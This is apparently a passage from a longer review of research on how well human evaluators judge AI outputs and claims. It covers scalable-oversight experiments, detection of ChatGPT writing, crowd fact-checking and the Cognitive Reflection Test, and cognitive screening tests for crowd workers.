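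Recchia, Mangat and colleagues study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their paper *Confirmation bias* (2025) used questions that do not resemble a reasoning test. In its first study, 192 people recruited on Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

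Afterwards the participants took four tests without help. Their final accuracy correlated at .25 with numeracy, which the researchers measured with problems about percentages and probabilities, and at .15 with the ability to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It had no significant correlation with a logic puzzle (p = .36) or with a newer version of the CRT (p = .37). The questions in that version involve little arithmetic. One asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. (Second, though "first" comes to mind.)

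Numeracy was the best predictor, which is odd because questions about surgery or Lojban grammar hardly need arithmetic. Numeracy scores may have reflected education, or a willingness to put effort into an online study. None of the test scores was a significant predictor in the researchers' regression models, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both of the fuller models of accuracy failed to converge and the simpler ones pooled people's near-random first guesses with their final answers.

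Four questions are also very few for measuring anyone's accuracy. A person whose long-run accuracy matched the group's average of 71% would get all four right about 25% of the time and no more than two right about 33% of the time. That much luck in the scores would hide all but a strong link. The lack of a correlation with the newer CRT therefore doesn't show that reflection is irrelevant, and the true correlation with numeracy could be well above .25.

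### Knowing the subject

An evaluator who already knows the right answer can also spot a wrong one. The researchers chose specialist questions largely to rule this out. Participants were right only 55% of the time before talking to GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards, which is less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

Some participants reached the right answer by questioning the model and reasoning about its responses, without already knowing the answer. Each of the 192 participants had one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong when the researchers asked it, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model's responses to the participant supported the right answer. Another 12 involved luck, slips, outside help or, in one case, prior knowledge. The remaining 40 participants, about 21% of the 192, used questions to expose contradictions in the model's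 responses, worked out the answer from information in those responses, or did both.

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking to a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model helped. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the oversight paper, reanalyzes their transcripts and points to another explanation. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they did not talk to the model at all. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

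Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, for an average of 70%. The model is right 75% of the time, including on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the model on the others, the average is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%. This is better than either the person or the model alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any of the model's answers. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

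The transcripts do not prove that people worked this way. Participants may have talked longer about harder questions, which would also link long conversations with wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gains. They did not find the link between long conversations and wrong answers on the experiment's other test, which asked about long stories that nobody had time to finish, so participants could know little in advance. Still, an evaluator who does well may be well informed rather than good at judging arguments, and a study that measures only reasoning cannot separate these explanations.

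In the team's main experiment, which gave evaluators more time, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48. Half the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The suggestions did not help; the two groups averaged 73% and 74%.

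Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. When participants found nothing that contradicted the answer, they often treated that as support for it. One participant who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

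This deference also makes it harder for any test to identify the best evaluators, because it makes everyone's scores similar. A person who always followed GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%. Among those who saw its answers without the extra suggestions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. Luck alone would produce about 6 points if people judged each question independently. Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%.

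The comparison is rough because the group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. If the result holds up, differences in ability show up mostly when evaluators form their own view before seeing the model's. Showing two opposing answers, as ordinary preference tasks do, may also help evaluators catch wrong answers. In the first study, participants who read GPT-3.5's arguments for both options did better on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, though not overall.

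The freelancers with experience of medicine, law or invented languages were not significantly more accurate than the rest. But the analysis was poorly suited to finding an effect of subject knowledge. Participants reported their experience as a yes or no, and the model estimated its effect across all 48 questions. If someone with medical experience did better on the surgery questions, the questions on law and Lojban would have diluted the advantage.

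### Telling human writing from ChatGPT's

The best evidence for fluid intelligence comes from a different task, telling human writing from AI writing. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) tested 194 US residents aged 18 to 34. Each participant read 48 short news items by people and 48 by ChatGPT (version 3.5), one at a time, and labelled each as human or AI. They also saw 48 pairs of social media comments and had to pick the one in each pair that a person had written. After excluding seven people who had pressed the same button almost every time, the researchers found an average accuracy of 57% for the news items and 78% for the comments. The side-by-side comparison probably made the comments easier.

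For the news items the main measure was d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one answer:

d′ = z(share of human texts called human) − z(share of AI texts called human)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who called every text human would be right half the time but have a d′ of 0. Participants averaged 0.40, which is low but better than chance. They did better on general news (0.54) than on science (0.21), perhaps because the style of news was more familiar. The professionals who judged GPT-5's answers approved 77% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones, which also gives a d′ of about 0.4.

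Fluid intelligence predicted success on both tasks. The researchers measured it with nine pattern puzzles from Raven's matrices, on which people averaged 62%. The slope for d′ was 0.81, which is the expected difference between a person who solved all nine puzzles and a person who solved none. A more realistic comparison is one standard deviation in puzzle scores, or about two puzzles, which went with a difference of 0.17 in d′. That amounts to a correlation of about .30 if the model had no other predictors. For the comments, the slope was 0.29, so the same two puzzles went with a difference of about 6 percentage points in accuracy, and the correlation is again about .3.

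Empathy, measured with a questionnaire, had no link with success on either task (p = .75 and .77). The results for executive function were less clear than the abstract suggests. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows on either side of it. The delay caused by conflicting arrows did not predict success on either task. Flanker accuracy did predict success with the comments (b = 0.32, p = .01) but fell just short of significance for the news items (p = .071). Average flanker accuracy was 94%, so low scores may mostly reflect inattention.

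Inattention could also have contributed to the Raven's result, because the puzzles came at the end of the behavioural tasks and someone who had stopped trying would do badly on everything. Even so, the Raven's result is better evidence than the Houston result in one respect. Completing geometric patterns has almost nothing in common with reading news items, so the correlation can't come from people solving the same kind of problem twice. The comments task also had the side-by-side format of RLHF, but its ground truth was authorship, and the study used a model that is now several generations old.

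### Authorship and quality

In most feedback for AI training, a model has written both answers, so recognising machine-written text does not help an evaluator choose between them. Recognising machine-written text may also rely on different cues from spotting wrong answers, since an evaluator can recognise a model's style without noticing its false claims, and vice versa.

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 Polish university students to each read one of three GPT-4-generated dialogues about exercise and mental health. The accurate version described effects on stress hormones and brain chemistry. The moderately pseudoscientific version included the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and the strongly pseudoscientific version included the claim that muscles produce electromagnetic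 fields that realign neural pathways. The students rated the dialogue's credibility from 1 to 7, then said whether they thought it was between two humans or involved an AI.

Students gave average credibility ratings of 5.30 to the accurate version, 3.73 to the moderate pseudoscience and 3.36 to the extreme pseudoscience, so they could tell accurate content from pseudoscience but hardly distinguished the moderate version from the extreme one. About 62% correctly said that an AI was involved. Credibility ratings did not depend on this, averaging 4.11 among students who identified the AI and 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human.

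Intellectual humility, the awareness that one's own views may be wrong, predicted how well students judged credibility but not how well they identified the AI. The researchers measured it with nine statements about health beliefs. More humble students gave lower credibility ratings to the moderate pseudoscience (a correlation of −.39) and the strong pseudoscience (−.46), but not to the accurate dialogue (−.04). This selectivity is desirable in an evaluator, since a general sceptic would have marked down the accurate dialogue too.

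An evaluator who marked text down for sounding like a machine might give worse feedback. Students identified the AI most often in the accurate dialogue (70%) and least often in the moderately pseudoscientific one (48%), although differences of this size could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

The humility result is tentative. Each dialogue had only 33 readers, and a direct test of the difference between −.04 and −.46 gives p = .074. A regression that combined the two pseudoscientific groups gave stronger evidence (p = .002), but each level of accuracy was represented by only one dialogue. The researchers did not measure education or numeracy, and students who knew more about health may have been both humbler and harder to fool.

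Humility is also a self-reported attitude, not a test score, so the study doesn't show whether fluid intelligence would produce the same split. Chein and colleagues found that people who solved more puzzles were better at recognising ChatGPT's writing. They asked participants how likely they were to share each news item, but not whether it was accurate or well written, so we don't know whether the better puzzle solvers were also better at judging the writing.

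## Crowd fact-checking and the Cognitive Reflection Test

In crowd fact-checking, evaluators judge whether a claim is true, and researchers compare their verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Marking a chatbot's answer as right or wrong is much the same task. Developers can also use the verdicts as training data, as they do with chatbot feedback, but automatic fact-checkers trained on them may learn any errors the evaluators share.

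Judging political claims differs from rating chatbot answers. People usually know who made a political claim, and they may like or dislike that person. They judge claims one at a time, while most RLHF evaluators choose between two answers. Truth in politics is often a matter of degree. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, grades claims on six levels from "true" to "pants on fire", and a verdict of "half true" is easier to dispute than the answer to a mathematics problem. But thousands of people have taken the CRT and then judged political claims or news headlines, so there is far more evidence for these tasks than for rating chatbot answers.

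### Six hundred workers and 180 statements

Roitero and colleagues gave their three reworded CRT questions to about 600 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who then rated the truthfulness of political statements. The pool contained 120 statements by US politicians, which PolitiFact had already graded, and 60 by Australian politicians, which RMIT ABC Fact Check had graded. In one of them, Rick Scott said in 2014 that Florida led the nation in access to free prekindergarten. (PolitiFact's verdict was "mostly true".)

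Each worker rated nine statements and had to give a link to evidence for every verdict. The researchers supplied a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' own pages. Two extra statements, one obviously true and one obviously false, served as gold questions to catch careless workers. Workers failed if they did not rate the true one higher. Over half of the people who started the task gave up, and another 12% to 22% failed the quality checks, depending on the rating scale.

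To measure discernment, the researchers subtracted each worker's standardised ratings of false statements from their standardised ratings of true ones, ignoring statements of intermediate truth. Discernment correlated with CRT scores at .154 overall, .128 on the US statements and .11 on the Australian ones. All three correlations are statistically significant but small. Roitero and colleagues call the link "moderate", although CRT scores account for only 2.4% of the variation in discernment overall and 1.6% on the US statements. Such generous labels are not unusual. *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 145 samples, describes a correlation of −.189 as medium-sized, although it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs.

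The correlation was almost as high for Australian politicians, and few American workers can have known much about them. This helps to rule out the possibility that the US correlation arose because people with high CRT scores know more about US politics.

The true correlation may be stronger than .154, because each worker's discernment score seems to have been based on only about five clearly true or false statements. If a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected lasting differences between workers and the rest was luck, the correlation between CRT scores and lasting discernment would be .154/√0.25, or about .31.

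Age predicted discernment almost as well as the CRT did (correlations of .125 and .154), with older workers doing better. Education and income did not predict it. Workers who called themselves liberal scored about 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who called themselves conservative, a larger gap than the roughly 0.25 that the CRT correlation implies between the top and bottom halves on the CRT. Opponents of a wall on the US southern border also did better than its supporters, but discernment did not differ significantly by party or by opinion on climate policy.

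### What a company would gain by screening

Suppose a company gives the CRT to applicants and keeps the top half. On a bell curve, the top half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is:

gain in discernment = r × 0.80 = 0.154 × 0.80 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

The improvement from screening would be hard to notice. A worker who passed would show better discernment than a randomly chosen applicant about 53% of the time. If workers' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, screening would raise average accuracy by 1.2 points. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth would raise discernment by about 0.27 standard deviations, but the company would have to test ten applicants for each one it hired.

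If the true correlation were .31, as in the example above, keeping the top half would raise lasting discernment by 0.25 standard deviations. That is a larger gain than the one measured in noisy scores, but the extra accuracy per verdict would be the same. The company would still have trouble using the test, because three questions give only four possible scores, too few to separate the top half exactly, and many online workers have seen the questions before. Combining several workers' votes may also change how much a small individual gain matters.

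### A second study with no gain at all

The case for screening depends on the correlation, which some of the same researchers later failed to find. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) reused the 180 statements with 302 new workers. They predicted in advance that workers with higher CRT scores would make smaller errors, measured as the average distance between a worker's ratings and the experts'. The data did not support this (β = 0.02, p = .152).

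A null result in a study of this size would normally be only weak evidence against a correlation. Because the researchers tested seven hypotheses, they required a p-value below .007. At that threshold, a sample of 302 people has only about a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of .154.

But the estimated relationship between CRT scores and accuracy was also negative, with higher-scoring workers making slightly larger errors. The p-value implies a partial correlation of about −.08, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −.20 to .03. That interval excludes .154, so the two studies conflict. Differences in method may partly explain the conflict. Draws and colleagues counted errors on statements of intermediate truth and adjusted for confidence, trust in politics and belief in science.

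The researchers were more successful at finding biases. Workers generally overrated the truthfulness of statements, and did so more when they liked the speaker (r = .25). More confident workers made larger errors (r = .20). So did workers with a stronger belief in science, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but this appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the other traits.

*Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024) reports that both crowds were only around 60% accurate when ratings were reduced to true or false, even after averaging ten workers' ratings of each statement. When nearly everyone struggles with a task, individual scores depend largely on luck, so a test is unlikely to predict them.

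La Barbera and colleagues then tried to improve the task. They recruited 200 workers on Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk, replaced the old statements (from 2007 to 2015) with ones from 2022, shortened the task and led workers through each judgement in steps. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points, to 82%. They made all these changes at once, so it is unclear which ones helped, and the new statements may have been easier. Still, the gain was far larger than the estimated benefit of CRT screening.

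To save time, they also dropped the CRT, citing the null result from Draws and colleagues. This was reasonable, but it means we don't know whether CRT scores would have predicted accuracy among workers who could do the job well.

### Open-mindedness, numeracy and politics

Kaufman, Haupt and Dow compared the CRT with a wider range of traits in *Who's in the Crowd Matters* (2022). They asked 265 Mechanical Turk workers and university students to judge tweets about COVID-19. People agreed more with experts if they had high CRT scores, were conscientious or trusted medical scientists. They agreed less if they were conservative or had a high need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Students did better than the Mechanical Turk workers, which the researchers attributed to differences in these traits.

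The result for trust is partly circular. People who trust medical scientists will tend to agree with expert verdicts on COVID-19 even if they can't judge the evidence. Selecting evaluators for trust might therefore increase their agreement with experts on COVID-19 without improving their judgments on other topics.

*Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison, in which 2,622 Americans on Prolific rated 20 headlines. Ten were real and ten were invented by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Participants also took short tests of cognitive reflection and numeracy, placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. The questionnaire measures how far people accept standards such as looking for reasons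 why they might be wrong. The researchers use it as an indicator of myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's own opinions.

| Trait | Correlation with discernment | Share of variation | Correlation corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | .43 | 18% | .54 |
| Conservatism | −.34 | 12% | −.37 |
| Numeracy | .25 | 6% | .42 |
| Cognitive reflection | .15 | 2% | .22 |

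The CRT figure is almost the same as Roitero and colleagues', although participants judged different material and had no search engine. Different groups of participants answered eight versions of the question, such as how accurate or how trustworthy a headline was. When the researchers combined all four traits in one model, the CRT significantly predicted discernment in only one version, where people chose "real" or "fake". Numeracy's position is less certain because the numeracy test was so easy that many people got full marks, which makes the correction for noise unreliable.

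Higher confidence was associated with better discernment (.31). Draws and colleagues found the opposite, so how well confidence predicts accuracy seems to depend on the task.

Selecting the top half on open-minded thinking would raise discernment by 0.43 × 0.80, or about 0.34 standard deviations, nearly three times the gain from the CRT. However, the participants had no reason to make themselves look open-minded. Applicants whose pay depended on their answers would have a reason, and they could easily guess that they should agree with a statement about looking for their own mistakes. The CRT is harder to fake this way, although people can look up the answers.

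Politics is a stronger predictor than the CRT in this study, but choosing evaluators by their politics would produce a crowd whose members share the same biases. In La Barbera and colleagues' improved task, Democrats and independents were each about 76% accurate and Republicans 65%, compared with 82% for the whole crowd. The researchers take this as evidence for the value of diverse opinions. They may be right, but a single political group also has fewer ratings to average for each statement, which would lower its accuracy anyway.

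### What the pooled data add

The CRT looks like a weak predictor in the studies so far, but a recent meta-analysis is more favourable. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people judged true and false headlines one at a time. Average accuracy was 68%.

They estimated the equivalent of d′, the measure that Chein and colleagues used for human and machine writing. It averaged 1.19 and rose by 0.66 for every two standard deviations in CRT score. For an unbiased person judging a typical headline, accuracy is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d′/2. That accuracy would be about 67% for someone one standard deviation below the average CRT score, 72% at the average and 78% one standard deviation above.

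Keeping only the top half of scorers would therefore raise accuracy from about 72% to nearly 77%, compared with a gain of just 1.2 points in the earlier example. High scorers were also more likely to call headlines false in general. An employer who checked only how many false claims applicants caught would mistake some of this tendency for skill.

CRT score had a larger effect than any other personal trait in the model, including political identity. Democrats' d′ was 0.42 higher than Republicans', and d′ rose by 0.38 for every two standard deviations of age. Education made no clear difference, as in Roitero and colleagues' study. The recruitment site and whether a headline's source was shown mattered about as much as personal traits. People on Mechanical Turk had a d′ 0.60 higher than people on Lucid, another recruitment site, and showing the source raised d′ by 0.44.

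Roozenbeek and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with politics predicting discernment better than the CRT. One reason may be that the meta-analysis included only Democrats and Republicans, so it could not distinguish moderates from strong partisans. It also had no measure of open-minded thinking, which may account for part of what the CRT seems to predict. Eight of the 31 studies had no CRT scores, so Sultan and colleagues filled in the average. The choice of headlines probably matters too.

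### Lazy or biased?

A dispute about why people believe false claims underlies these comparisons. In their 2019 paper *Lazy, Not Biased*, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people believe false news mostly because they fail to think it through, and that the wish to defend their own side plays a fairly small part. If so, people with high CRT scores should be better at rejecting falsehoods, including those that suit their politics.

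The rival account gives political identity a central role. In one version, associated with Dan Kahan and colleagues, reasoning ability can worsen people's judgments, because clever partisans are better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe. Roozenbeek and colleagues favour a more moderate "integrative" account, in which analytical skill matters but partisanship and myside bias matter more.

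Their main evidence, the correlation of .43 for open-minded thinking, fits both positions. Pennycook and Rand also attribute belief in false news to a lack of open-mindedness. A person who says that one should look for contrary evidence may be less partisan, more willing to think, or both. The correlation with political views is better evidence for the integrative account, but conservatives could do worse for reasons other than bias, such as having encountered more unreliable news.

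The meta-analysis is a more direct test because the researchers classified headlines by which party they favoured. People were no better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines favoured their side, but they were more inclined to call them true. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Whether news matched people's politics had no detectable effect on their discernment, but they were considerably more sceptical of news that went against their politics (d = 0.78).

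Sultan and colleagues also found that this tilt was slightly stronger among people with high CRT scores, as Kahan's account predicts. They recommend caution because the effect was small and other large studies did not find it. The table uses their estimates to show how often people would believe a typical false headline, leaving out effects they could not distinguish from zero. High and low scorers are one standard deviation above and below average, and the headlines are equally far from neutral.

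| CRT score | False headline suits the reader's side | False headline suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 14% |
| Average | 32% | 22% |
| Low | 40% | 32% |

These figures partly support both accounts. High scorers would believe fewer of the falsehoods that suited their own side (24%) than low scorers would believe of those that suited the other side (32%). As Pennycook and Rand argue, reasoning well does protect against false beliefs. But the gap between the two columns is no smaller for high scorers, so selecting evaluators by CRT score would reduce their errors without removing the political slant.

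There is less support for the idea that low scorers are lazy. If high scorers do better because they stop and think, a time limit should reduce their advantage. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that people with higher CRT scores kept essentially all of their advantage under a time limit. In Roozenbeek and colleagues' data, people who took longer over the headlines were, if anything, slightly less discerning (r = −.08). High scorers may know more or recognise dubious claims more quickly. Low scorers may also have put less effort into both the CRT and the headlines.

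Whether reasoning or bias matters more may depend on the subject. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites work by Nahon and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines, in which a bias towards anti-vaccination claims predicted belief in misinformation better than the ability to tell true from false did.

*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* suggests a similar explanation for the conflict between the two accounts. Support for Pennycook and Rand's view comes mainly from studies of soft news, such as sensational or human-interest stories, while evidence for motivated reasoning comes mostly from arguments about policy. In a combined analysis of earlier studies and in new experiments in the United States and Greece, people with high CRT scores showed more political bias than others, but only on hard news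 about policy. These people were also better at telling true news from false in the combined analysis, but not consistently in the experiments.

The statements in Roitero and colleagues' study, on subjects such as preschool access and carbon taxes, are closer to hard news, which might explain why the CRT predicted less there than in the meta-analysis. Evaluators who check a model's answers about tax or immigration do a similar task. If most of them lean the same way politically, their mistakes will too, and a reward model will learn the political slant along with the facts. A CRT requirement would not prevent this, so the developer would also need to recruit people with different politics.

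## Cognitive tests and routine labelling work

Before chatbots created demand for preference data, crowd workers mostly tagged pictures, transcribed handwriting or marked sentences as positive or negative. Researchers hoped short cognitive tests could predict who would do this work well. A platform could then test each new worker once and use the scores for many kinds of task, whereas trial questions written for one task are of little use for another.

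These tests mostly measure attention, memory and language rather than reasoning. Some of the correlations are much higher than those in fact-checking, though the highest come from the weakest designs.

### Twenty-four people in a laboratory

Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues gave 24 people eight pencil-and-paper tests and eight typical crowd tasks (*Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, 2017). Four tests were visual, such as finding a figure hidden in a pattern, and four tested English fluency, such as unscrambling words. In the tasks, participants judged which of two buildings was taller or closer, looked for items in a picture, sorted birds into four types, restored distorted text, proofread sentences, classified sentiment and solved riddles.

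Participants' average test scores correlated at .89 with their average task scores. Even with only 24 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .76 to .95, so chance does not explain the correlation. But it may have been inflated because some tests closely resembled the tasks, as in the Houston experiment. Language may also have inflated it, because none of the participants was a native English speaker, and those with better English would have had an advantage in half the tests and several of the tasks.

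The results were much weaker for predicting how well a person will do a particular task, which is what an employer needs. The researchers built a model for each task from the test scores. Predicted and actual scores correlated at .76 on average when the models were fitted to everyone's results, but at only .35 when each model predicted the score of someone left out of its data. A drop like this is normal with so many predictors and so few people. Among 24 people, eight useless predictors would be expected to account for 8/23, or 35%, of the variation by chance, which corresponds to a correlation of about .59.

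The models did best on birds and sentiment, with correlations above .5, and worst on building heights and proofreading. Even the best predictions missed a person's score by about 20 percentage points on average.

### Six minutes of tests

The laboratory session took up to two hours, far too long for a screening test. In 2019 members of the same group tried a quicker version with 102 workers on Mechanical Turk. It had five tests of executive function, which together took 6.2 minutes on average:

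- the Stroop and flanker tasks, for ignoring distracting information
- a task-switching test, in which the rule changes between judging a letter and judging a number
- an N-back test with a gap of three steps, for working memory
- a pointing test, in which people click every square on the screen without repeating one.

The workers then spent about 37 minutes classifying the sentiment of sentences, counting malaria-infected cells, finding objects in paintings, proofreading, and transcribing George Washington's papers. Test scores correlated at .47 with average accuracy and accounted for 22% of its variation. Age, gender, and education made no significant difference.

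For each task, the researchers reported which test results were most useful to a prediction model, but not the correlation between each test and the task. Stroop and flanker results helped predict scores on the sentiment, counting and paintings tasks, while task-switching results helped for transcription and proofreading. Selecting the half of the workers with the best predicted scores raised accuracy on all five tasks, but the gains were modest. On sentiment, the selected half averaged 88%, compared with 84% for all workers.

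Some of the useful predictors look more like signs of effort than of ability. The Stroop measures that helped were plain accuracy and speed, which also suffer when someone presses keys carelessly, rather than the Stroop effect, the drop in performance when a word and its colour conflict, which is meant to isolate control over attention. Time spent on the instructions, which is hardly a cognitive ability, also helped to predict accuracy in labelling sentiment.

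The researchers suggested that the tests could be used to match each worker to a suitable task rather than to favour an elite. Selecting the best half for each task would qualify 11 of the 102 workers for all five tasks and 18 for none. If the five selections were unrelated, about three workers would fall into each group (102/32). Much of what the model predicted was therefore common to all the tasks, whether that was general ability or diligence.

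### CrowdCog

Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020) used these results to build a live system, *CrowdCog*, and tested it with 574 new workers. A worker who accepted a job first took up to two of the five tests, chosen at random. The system then estimated the worker's accuracy on each task for which it had the relevant test results, using models of the kind developed in 2019. It picked a task at random from those where the estimate met a threshold and gave the worker up to three questions. If no task qualified, the worker could come back and take more tests.

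The researchers compared this with a baseline in which workers chose their own tasks, and with a common filter that admitted only workers who had completed 1,000 jobs on the platform with at least 95% approved.

| Task | Test results used | Baseline | CrowdCog | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Stroop speed, flanker effect, time on instructions | 58.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Counting cells | Stroop accuracy, flanker effect, pointing speed | 57.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
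| Objects in paintings | Stroop accuracy, flanker speed, pointing accuracy | 65.0% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Transcription | Task-switching accuracy and effect | 69.5% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

The researchers describe the improvement over generic or random assignment as 5% to 20%, but across individual tasks it ranged from under 1 percentage point for transcription to nearly 25 for sentiment. A version that only recommended tasks also beat the baseline overall, but was less accurate than direct assignment on all four tasks.

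The prediction for transcription probably failed because it relied entirely on the task-switching test. People normally slow down and make more mistakes when the rule changes, but these workers showed no significant change in speed or accuracy. The test had only eight trials with a rule change and eight without, so a single mistake changed a worker's accuracy on that type of trial by 12.5 percentage points. Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control*, report that measurement problems have long hampered research on individual differences in attention. They offer new versions of the Stroop and flanker tasks that take less than three minutes each.

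The gain on sentiment has a different problem, a very low baseline of 58%. CrowdCog's 83% was no better than the 84% that unselected workers averaged on a very similar task in the 2019 study. If careful workers score 84% and people who click at random among the three options score 33%, a baseline of 58% implies that about half the answers were random. The tests may have helped mainly by keeping out people who answered at random.

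The tests also gave workers a chance to leave. Of the 239 who started under direct assignment, only 63 (26%) received a task, and most of the others left after one round of tests. Those who stayed had shown some persistence, which the baseline did not require.

CrowdCog was not significantly more accurate than the track-record filter, which costs nothing extra. The researchers estimated that collecting three CrowdCog answers to each of the 42 questions would cost $16.38 for the answers and $31.93 for the tests. They point out that nine baseline answers per question would cost slightly more in total and were less accurate. But a company that filtered by track record would pay only the $16.38. The tests are more attractive for new workers, who have no record, or for a platform that can reuse the scores across many jobs.

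Paulino, Guimarães and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Cognitive Personalization of Microtask Design*, used similar tests on 134 workers to decide who should get an easier version of a task. Their model predicted task accuracy 95% of the time, although they warn that the dataset was small. The easier version could yield less information, because it offered three sentiment labels, while the standard version offered seven, including "sarcasm" and "courage".

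### Vocabulary and relevance

A vocabulary test is closer to the work of judging text. Samimi, Ravana and colleagues, in *Effects of objective and subjective competence* (2017), asked 154 crowd workers whether web pages were relevant to a search request, and compared their answers with those of the professional assessors at TREC, a long-running series of search system evaluations. After every four pages, the workers took a ten-item test in which they chose the word closest in meaning to a given one.

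Vocabulary scores correlated with accuracy at .32. Workers who got nine or ten words right agreed with the professionals on 76% of pages (kappa .57), compared with 62% (kappa .30) for those who got four to eight. Two TREC assessors typically agree with each other 70% to 80% of the time, so the high scorers agreed with the professionals about as often as another professional would.

The true relationship may be stronger than .32, because each accuracy score came from only four judgements and luck alone would produce almost all of the variation within each group.

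Carelessness could have pushed the correlation the other way, because someone who clicks at random does badly on both the vocabulary test and the web page judgements. The researchers discarded any set of judgements with a vocabulary score of three or less, which removed 81 of 400 sets. Someone clicking at random has about a 22% chance of scoring at least four. If all 81 discarded sets were random, about 23 other random sets would have passed the cutoff, nearly all of them in the low-scoring group. Removing them would raise that group's accuracy only from 62% to about 64%. Random clicking therefore explains little of the gap, though half-hearted work could explain more.

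Samimi and colleagues also asked workers to rate their confidence and their knowledge of the topic after each page. Workers were right 73% of the time when they were very confident and 48% when they were not confident, although few judgements fell into the latter group. Claimed knowledge was not a useful guide to accuracy, so asking applicants what they know is a poor substitute for testing them. Workers who reported extensive knowledge did worst, at 60%, while those who reported minimal knowledge were right about two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that incompetent workers may overrate their knowledge. Alternatively, people who know a subject may have firmer opinions and disagree with the assessor more often.

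The researchers also ranked search systems by the majority verdicts of each vocabulary group and compared the results with the official ranking. Based on each system's top ten results, the high-vocabulary group's verdicts put about 92% of pairs of systems in the official order, and the low-vocabulary group's about 86%. Based on the top 1,000, the figures were 95% and 93%. Differences between evaluators can thus shrink considerably by the time their judgements are put to use.

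### Testing people on the job itself

Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, studied work-sample tests using photographs of cattle. In an easy task, workers looked for a balloon-like membrane behind a cow, a sign of calving. In a hard task, they decided whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of what was visible.

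The researchers made a short test from each task and used both tests to select workers for both tasks. They also recruited some workers without a filter and others who held Amazon's "Masters" badge, a general certificate from the platform. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers combined their answers with a weighted vote.

| Workers admitted by | Accuracy on easy task | Accuracy on hard task |
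|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |

The hard test selected the more accurate workers regardless of task difficulty. Morinaga and colleagues had expected each test to work best for its own task, and they suggest that the tests may also measure how diligently people answer. The pass marks support this, because someone guessing would pass the easy test (two options, pass mark of eight out of ten) about 5% of the time, but the hard test (five options, pass mark of five out of seven) only about 0.5% of the time.

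Each filtered group had only 16 to 26 workers. The reported significance tests treat the images as the sample, so a few unusually good or bad workers could have affected the results more than the small p-values indicate. This may explain why the Masters group did worse than unfiltered workers on the hard task.

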